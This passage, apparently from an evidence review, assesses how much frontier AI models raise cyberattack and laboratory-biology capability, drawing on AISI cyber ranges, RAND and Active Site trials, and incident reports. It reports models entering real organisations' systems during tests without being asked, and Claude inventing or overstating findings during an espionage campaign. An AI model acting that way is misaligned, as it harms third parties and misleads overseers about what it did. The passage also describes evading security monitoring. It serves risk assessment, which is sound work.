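How the models succeeded matters at least as much as their scores. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and combined what they learned on different machines. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. In the museum example, this is like Nell working out how to open a lock that no magazine had covered, with the rest of the building still to get through.

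This result is also hard to explain by memorization. AISI had just built the network, so no published solution existed, and the models had no internet access, unlike those in AISI's earlier hacking tests.

### How secure the simulated company was

Several features of the test made it easier than attacking a well-run company. The most important was probably a mistake in the network's settings, which let the models reach the protected internal systems from the start. AISI had intended them to break into some outer machines first and attack the internal systems from there. The models still had no passwords, but AISI regards the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold inside the network.

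The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a defended network from the inside and much weaker evidence that they can get in from the outside. Real attackers often gain a foothold in other ways, such as tricking an employee, so an attack from the inside is worth testing. But AISI had meant to test both stages. In the next version of the range, it plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside, so that it can score each stage separately.

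AISI also had to switch off a group of Windows protections that use virtualisation, the technique of running one computer system inside another. The whole range ran on virtual machines, where these protections did not work well. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a separate area that the rest of the system can't easily read. The models might have found another route with the protections on, but the test can't show that they would have.

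The systems had only the updates issued before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind. By then, the makers of its software had probably published and fixed some of its flaws. The models could not look these up during the test, and it is not unusual for an organisation to be ten weeks behind on updates. Still, because Zero Energy was not fully patched, it was an easier target in this respect than the FrontierCyber challenges that use the latest software.

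The company in the simulation was also small and unusually simple. It had no real users, and it ran all of its systems on its own premises with no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is uncommon today. It is unclear whether this helped the models. A larger company's network takes longer to explore and has more false trails, but the company also has more forgotten servers, careless employees and old software to exploit.

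No security team was watching for the attack or responding to it. The objective was also narrow and did not require the models to stay in the network for weeks, copy large amounts of data unnoticed or damage anything, as a real attacker might want to.

As in its other tests, AISI switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions, and it vets people who want broader access for security work.

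AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person directing the model could also improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical for hacking. Of OpenAI's criteria for that level, Zero Energy best matches the one about new kinds of attack on hardened targets. It matches that criterion more closely than the tests OpenAI's experts ran on two hardened systems, because the models in Zero Energy received only a goal, while the experts' role in the other tests is less clear. The main doubt is whether Zero Energy's network should count as hardened, since it had missing updates, some protections turned off and an accidental opening in its defences.

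Many real companies have faults like these, and often worse ones, though the models might have failed if AISI had built a network without them. The NCSC took the result seriously, saying in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

All three models tested on Zero Energy came from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute expects to test other companies' models on it, but until then the results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google in attacks of this kind.

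### The same models on single tasks and whole scenarios

Irregular has tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on both isolated tasks and multi-stage attacks, so its results allow a fairly direct comparison. For the multi-stage attacks, it uses CyScenarioBench.

Irregular starts each scenario from a real incident and works out what choices the attackers had. It arranges these in an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes and the conditions each step requires. It then builds a new network in which a model can follow or miss those routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how easily they are deceived, or meeting recordings that contain useful information. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training.

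The isolated tasks, which Irregular calls Atomic Challenges, cover three areas. The last of them, evasion, is about avoiding security tools. Irregular reported these average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

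Sol scored nearly as well as Astra in the first two rows, but Astra succeeded more than twice as often on whole scenarios. This is expected, because the chance of failing somewhere in a chain grows with each step. A model that succeeds at 90% of single steps would complete a chain of 12 independent steps about 28% of the time, which is close to Sol's score.

The same calculation doesn't explain Astra's result. A model that succeeds at every step should complete every chain, however long, but Astra completed only 59%. The scenarios must be harder in some way than the single tasks in the first two rows. The individual steps may be harder, or Astra may sometimes have chosen the wrong route or lost track of what it had done. Irregular records such errors but has not published how many of Astra's failures each kind caused.

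Weak evasion could also explain why Astra failed some of the scenarios. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that react to what the attacker does, and Astra succeeded at only about half of the single evasion tasks. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of its 22 single tasks at least once. Astra never failed in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. Weak evasion can't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol, though, because their evasion scores were almost identical.

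Astra's remaining weakness was mostly inconsistency. It succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If each scenario counted equally towards the average, Astra succeeded in about two-thirds of its runs on those nine. This inconsistency would matter less to an attacker who can try several times, or who has many possible victims, than to one who has a single chance at one target.

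With only ten scenarios, one unusually easy or hard case can move the average by several points. Irregular also acknowledges that its simulations can't reproduce everything about a real organisation, and that its methods for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still crude.

### Attacks with nobody watching

The lack of human defenders is the largest remaining difference between these ranges and a well-protected company. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a model could set off any number of alarms without penalty. AISI said in April that it therefore could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and that it planned ranges with active monitoring and a real-time response. Zero Energy had endpoint protection that could automatically block a malicious program, but nobody would have investigated a warning.

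Even a small chance of discovery matters over a long attack. Suppose a model never fails at any of the 32 steps, but each step carries a 2% chance that a security team will notice and stop the attack. The model then finishes only 52% of the time (0.98^32). Defenders would also make retries less useful, because each extra attempt gives them another chance to notice. The models in Zero Energy worked by trial and error, so active monitoring might have hindered them more than it would a model that knew exactly what to do.

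However, a model might set off fewer alarms if it had a reason to avoid them. A range that ignores alarms gives it no such reason, so it can't show how well the model evades detection when it tries. Irregular's evasion tasks do reward avoiding detection, and their results suggest that the models are weak at it, with no improvement from Sol to Astra. AISI's exercise on its own cloud platform was less reassuring, because the basic alert system missed everything the autonomous agent did.

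Defenders would also have to act quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about as long as an office is empty overnight, and its fastest took a third of that time. If a company's staff check security alerts only in the morning, the attack might already be over.

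## Randomised trials of people with and without a model

The models worked alone in the tests on simulated networks, but governments and AI companies also worry about people with little skill who ask a model for help. Such a person has to ask useful questions, tell good answers from bad ones, and then do the work. Question tests don't measure whether a novice can do this, because experts write the questions and nobody acts on the answers. Tests of models working alone don't measure it either, because no novice takes part.

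To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. In the museum example, they could give half a class of apprentice locksmiths a chatbot, leave the other half with the magazine article, and count how many in each half open the case. They would need to assign the apprentices at random. If the apprentices chose for themselves, the keenest might all take the chatbot, and their extra effort would be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

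IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition run by the company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, but less skilled teams did worse. The agents may have misled the weaker teams, or the weakest teams may have been the most likely to use AI. Because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

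An author of the main biology trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that randomised trials measure the combined effect of a model's maximum ability and the participants' ability to use it. Suppose a model answers 90% of well-put questions correctly, and a novice puts the question well half the time and can carry out good advice 40% of the time. The novice then succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4). A model that answers 99% of well-put questions correctly would raise this only to about 20%, while teaching the novice to ask well every time would raise it to 36%.

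### A hacking trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran for the AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others worked without AI. The participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, with challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

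The trial found no statistically significant overall uplift in completing the chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it for novices, and 5 points higher for technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone in both groups failed.

The 18-point difference could be a large real effect or mostly luck. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group, and the margin of error would be about 22 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a small decrease to an increase of 40 points. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help the least skilled most, as other studies have found, though the opposite happened in the Hack The Box competition. But the technical participants may also have had less room to improve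 on an easy chain.

When nearly everyone fails, a trial provides little evidence about relative uplift, because even a doubling of a tiny success rate would be too small to notice. It does provide some evidence about absolute risk, since people of ordinary skill could rarely complete the harder attacks with these models and this much time.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give novices enough basic skill or motivation to get started. An attacker who starts and then stalls does little damage, but may persist longer and learn more than one who gives up immediately.

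Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they lose some of the benefit of randomisation because they count only people who succeeded. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, including their times would understate how much AI sped people up.

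The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Unlike AISI's range tests, the trial therefore measured the help available from models with safeguards in place.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published the trial in May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which used the same challenges to test Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, instead of human participants. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. In the original trial, people had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder attacks even with a chatbot's help.

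The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. People stepped in only occasionally, when a program had stopped responding.

The models were newer than those in the trial, and they were working as agents, which run commands and read the results themselves, instead of as chatbots that tell a person what to type. To separate the effects of these two changes, RAND would also have needed to test the 2025 models as agents and give the 2026 models to people as chatbots. Most of the improvement would be due to the change of format if the 2025 agents had solved most of the challenges, or to the newer models if people with 2026 chatbots had solved them. Either change might also have achieved little without the other.

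Other tests suggest that both mattered. GPT-5, one of the models in RAND's trial, had already beaten half of the professionals in Lin and colleagues' test on a university network when it was given a good scaffold. On AISI's ranges, newer models got further than older ones even though all of them worked as agents.

The change from chatbot to agent also removed most of the human's part in the attack. In the trial, a participant could get good advice from the model and still fail by mistyping a command or misreading an error message. In the re-test, Claude Code read the error messages itself. The re-test is therefore an autonomous task test, and the difference between its results and the trial's does not measure uplift. To measure uplift from agents, researchers would have to give them to novices and compare those novices with a control group.

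Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, because the prompts required no expertise. But RAND researchers installed the agent, wrote the prompts and noticed when a program had stopped responding, and a novice might have trouble with any of these tasks. The researchers acknowledge that some people still find installation daunting, although a chatbot can help.

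In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, so the reported figures may understate the cost of solving everything from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues also see a practical danger in this, since an organisation that only partly cleans up after one attack may make the next one cheaper.

The targets were vulnerable systems with nobody defending them. RAND's results are good evidence that an unskilled person can now attack some unpatched systems, or will be able to soon. They don't show what such a person could do against a company with current software and an alert security team. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders.

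### Eight weeks in a laboratory

An AI agent can attack a computer by itself, but a person still has to handle the cells and liquids in an ordinary biology laboratory. The largest public trial of whether models help with such work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

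The participants worked alone on five tasks and had to find out how to do each one. Three of the tasks, which the researchers called the core tasks, modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Such filters therefore can't explain the results, though they might partly explain those of RAND's trial. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

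The table combines results from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial. It shows the percentage of each group that succeeded.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
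| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen before the trial began. Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without them. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher success rate.

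The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

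Most of the people who completed all three tasks would probably have done well at any task. In the group without models, 12% produced the virus, or about nine people. Five of those nine also assembled the DNA, compared with only 18% of the whole group. In the group with models, about 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA, so this group lost its lead on the DNA task.

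Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

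The ratio of 1.4 is for a single typical task. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals extend below 1, so AI may have reduced success, but an increase of three times or more is unlikely.

### Progress without completion

Models seem to have helped people more with getting partway through a task than with finishing it. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of the DNA task. The probability that models helped people to get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The higher rates on 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps of a task come in sequence. A few extra people who start a task and persist will raise the rates for several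 steps at once.

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Its success rate was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, which was a significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks, so one significant result could be due to chance.

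This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's trial. In both trials, models helped novices to begin but had no clear effect on how many finished. In a longer trial, some of the extra progress might have led to completed tasks, but the group without models might also have caught up.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but between the second and eighth weeks they became less confident that the models were helping. Meanwhile, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Many participants with models may not have used them as effectively as they could have, since 40% never uploaded a picture. However, those who uploaded more pictures or used the models more did no better at growing cells.

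Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The laboratory was fully equipped, and the participants did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Other features made it harder, including the eight-week limit and bans on asking other people for help and on studying outside the sessions.

The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists' medians, 30% and 40%, were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated the novices' ability. But the ratio between those medians was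 1.3, about the same as the trial's later estimate for the core tasks, while the forecasters with strong records predicted a doubling, from 8% to 16%.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

A trial of computer-based biology tasks gave a very different result with models from the same period. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems. Six were question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and two involved longer work such as coding. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

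Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the probability. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, and its lower end corresponds to an accuracy of about 12%. Even that lower end is a substantial improvement, and the high end of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task only just reaches it.

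On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, above the experts' 22%. On LAB-Bench, novices with models scored 42%, but models alone scored 61%. In most cases, participants would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. They did not know which answers to trust, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects. People with models scored 28% on it, against 21% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think the exchange between person and model helped with these more open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online, which may explain some of the advantage.

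Models gave no uplift on one set, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the main information needed, so the people without models did not have to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from models finding and explaining information, which helps less when someone already has the right document.

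The trial was small and only partly randomised. It had 57 participants. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the questions in six of the eight sets. These ten alternated between working with and without models. Alternating controls for differences between people, but habits may have carried over from one condition to the other. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than ordinary novices.

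Under the definitions used here, most of this trial tested a model's knowledge through a human user. It shows that novices can extract much, but not all, of that knowledge. In Active Site's trial, novices also had to act on the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The difference between the trials is consistent with that, but the laboratory tasks were also longer and covered different material.

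### How much of the barrier is in the hands

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the difference. A chatbot can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice may still fail to recognise unhealthy ones. Several scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people rely too heavily on this explanation. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

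They also distinguish three sources of tacit knowledge. Some of it is expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is physical skill, such as a steady hand. The rest is spread across groups whose members each know part of a method. A model might supply the expert judgment if its training data contains enough examples, but it could do much less to supply physical skill.

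Active Site's results partly support this view. About four in five participants learned to measure small volumes accurately, and most of the others may have been dropouts, whom the researchers counted as failures. More than half of the people without models learned to grow human cells, although they had no teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. The popularity of YouTube suggests that people can learn some of this skill by watching, even where written instructions fail.

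But basic skill was not enough for the whole workflow. About one person in eight without models produced the virus, and fewer than one in five assembled the DNA. Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 American biology degrees awarded in 2022 as evidence that many people can acquire laboratory skills. The skills are common, but most of those graduates had teachers and several years to learn, so the figure doesn't show that a novice working alone could easily acquire all of them.

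The best evidence on what stopped people comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), a later study of the trial's records. It reconstructs what participants asked the models and what they did next, concentrating on the DNA task. That task begins with choosing which of the supplied materials to use and how to combine them, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

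According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who got that far in the group with models used the wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several materials, of which only some were right. Since only 12 completed the task, that count made it look as though most of the others had failed at the bench.

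Of the 48 people who started the task and failed, 31 had therefore made a wrong decision before the practical work began. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan. Tacit knowledge could hardly have helped the 31, because their plans would never have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. AISI had seen a similar weakness when it asked models to design plasmids.

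Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%). If everyone who started the task had received a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have completed it, nearly double the 18% in the group without models. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at practical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues analysed only the notebooks of people who had models. Hong and colleagues found that both groups had asked for the right materials at similar rates, but they used the original count, which Rodriguez and colleagues showed to be misleading. Without the same analysis of the other group's notebooks, we can't tell whether the models' advice was worse than what people found online.

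Participants often began with a bad plan even though they had access to strong models, including o3, which had beaten nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Part of the gap between biology scores and laboratory results therefore arises because experts write the test questions carefully, whereas novices asking for advice don't know which details to mention. Hong and colleagues make a similar point, adding that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert might get much more from the same model.

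### Evidence about later models

AISI's own studies had been less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with access to models could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

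A large uplift in writing feasible plans is less surprising, because that task is closer to Zhang and colleagues' problems than to Active Site's main test. The other finding shows that novices can succeed, but not how many would have done so without a model. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the people without a model grew human cells.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and handle badly written prompts better. This is a reason to expect more uplift now, especially on the DNA task, but it is evidence about the models' advice and doesn't show what novices would do with it. In November 2026, they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

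Trials take much longer than the gap between model releases, and four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR describes finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on it full-time for more than a year. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests given to each new model still predict what people can do. It also wants trials with teams of experts, who could pose a greater danger than novices. Experts are harder to recruit, however, and their success at original research is harder to define.

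After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would have almost no chance of distinguishing 7% from the 6.6% of people who completed the tasks without models in 2025, but it would probably detect an increase of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy.

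## Attacks observed on real organisations

In an attack on a real company, the passwords, forgotten servers and security staff are all real, whereas AISI's ranges had no defenders at work. An incident report can therefore show that an AI-assisted attack worked on an organisation that was trying to keep intruders out. It usually can't give a success rate, because nobody ran the attack a fixed number of times and recorded every result.

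### What incident reports miss

Reports cover only the attacks that somebody notices. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three, and neither had detected the break-in.

Investigators are also more likely to catch careless attackers. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use AI, and investigators catch half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Of the 55 caught, 50 (91%) would be careless, so AI-assisted attacks would look clumsier than they are.

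An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The data leave out anyone who used a different company's model, ran an open-weight model on their own computer, or misused Anthropic's models without being detected.

The organisation that writes a report also chooses which cases and details to include. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. These organisations may also have products to sell. Amazon's account of one campaign ends by recommending Amazon's security products, and Anthropic's account of another encourages security teams to use AI.

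Anthropic's first account of the break-ins was incomplete, and the company later withdrew part of its explanation. Its search of about 141,000 test runs missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which it found in August while assembling records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, 2026). In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

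How much of the work people did is often the hardest thing to find out about an attack. An AI company can read what attackers typed to its model, but not what they did with other tools. The victim sees commands arriving on its servers without knowing whether a person or the model decided to send them.

### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes in detail an attacker who had limited skill and relied heavily on AI. AWS's investigators could see so much because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

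Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS doesn't name.

AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used an old, publicly known technique to get in through management pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet and protected only with weak passwords. AWS does not say whether the firewalls had the latest updates, but updates would hardly have mattered because they don't fix weak passwords.

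The attacker then entered internal networks and, in several organisations, took over the system that manages user accounts. AWS doesn't give the number of organisations, but it must be lower than 600 because some owned several of the firewalls. AWS also doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so a success rate can't be calculated.

The attacker had much less success with software vulnerabilities. Their notes mention several published ones and record that attempts to exploit them repeatedly failed because the owners had patched the software, the necessary connections were closed, or the flaw didn't affect the installed version. In one organisation, the attacker concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected".

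Failures on patched software are weak evidence about the skill of the attacker or the AI models, because the flaws had already been fixed. AWS has better evidence that the attacker's skill was limited. It found that the attacker could not compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed, or think of another approach when the standard one didn't work. The models supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan.

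AWS also takes the attacker's habit of leaving well-defended targets for easier ones as a sign of a lack of skill. That may be right, but a skilled attacker with many easy targets available would also skip the well-defended ones.

The models had a large part in choosing what to do next. They wrote attack plans with ranked tasks and estimated chances of success. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further into it. AWS does not describe a model running an intrusion by itself, so the attacker seems to have carried out or supervised the steps. The record doesn't show how often the attacker ignored the models' advice.

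This case is closer to RAND's trial with chatbots than to its later test of Claude Code. In both the case and the trial, people with AI could get started but had trouble with the harder stages. Here, though, getting started was enough to do real damage, because the attackers needed only a password to get into hundreds of firewalls.

AWS believes an operation of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. The attacker had an unusual amount of custom software for one person, and the code showed signs that AI had written it. But criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before they had language models. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 600 firewalls the same attacker would have entered without AI.

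### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

A few months earlier, a much better-organised group had given an AI agent most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

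Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among about 30 targets. If that means five, about one target in six was breached. The real number could be higher, since Anthropic could confirm only intrusions it had evidence for. News reports sometimes confused the number of targets with the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, begins by describing at least 30 breaches.

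Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It doesn't say whether this is a share of actions, time or something else. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%. But those few minutes included the decision to attack, which matters more than the same time spent scanning a network.

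Claude chose most of the steps within each stage, while people chose the targets and decided when to go on to the next stage. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take.

The estimate also leaves out the work that came before the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that coordinated Claude's work, and that this was the hardest part. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. If so, Claude greatly increased what a capable group could do, but the case doesn't show that a novice could have done the same.

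Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a capture-the-flag test, a model must submit the flag to score, but a real intrusion has no such check, so anyone who counted successes from Claude's own reports would have counted too many.

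Anthropic says that Claude discovered vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them, but doesn't say whether those vulnerabilities were already public or whether the victims' systems were patched. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, so their methods were mostly familiar even if some of the vulnerabilities were new.

Security specialists criticised these omissions. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Toby Murray made the same point in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency,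 noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done equally well.

These gaps make it hard to measure Claude's contribution, but they cast little doubt on the finding that an AI agent carried out large parts of several real intrusions. No model had completed AISI's 32-step range by then, but models could already help a good deal with long attacks because the attackers had people to check the work and restart it when it went astray.

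### New flaws in criminal hands

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse contains stronger evidence that attackers can use AI to exploit unpublished vulnerabilities. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it to take over at least four sites.

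Nobody had documented the flaw, so installing published fixes would probably not have protected those sites. Anthropic does not say how many other sites resisted the attack. The activist used Claude to write and debug the exploit and ran a team of AI agents for other parts of the campaign. It is unclear who first noticed the flaw and how skilled the activist was without AI.

Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, had AI agents search security products and network equipment for flaws. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and got into several, but Anthropic doesn't link any break-in to one of the new flaws. The group got some of its access through weak or stolen passwords.

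Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual. They don't contradict the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks that autumn involved no new weaknesses, since a few attackers may have been finding new ones while most still had no need to.

### Real systems entered during tests

In 2026, models also attacked real organisations without being asked to. They did this during hacking tests, to achieve the goals they had been given. The table lists six of these targets. OpenAI (2026) described the attack on the website, and the AI Security Institute described the one on the open-source project.

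| Target | Model | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the same name as a fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7 | Basic weaknesses | Took passwords and several hundred rows of data |
| Security company | Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software package that the company's scanner ran | Used leaked credentials to enter a live database |
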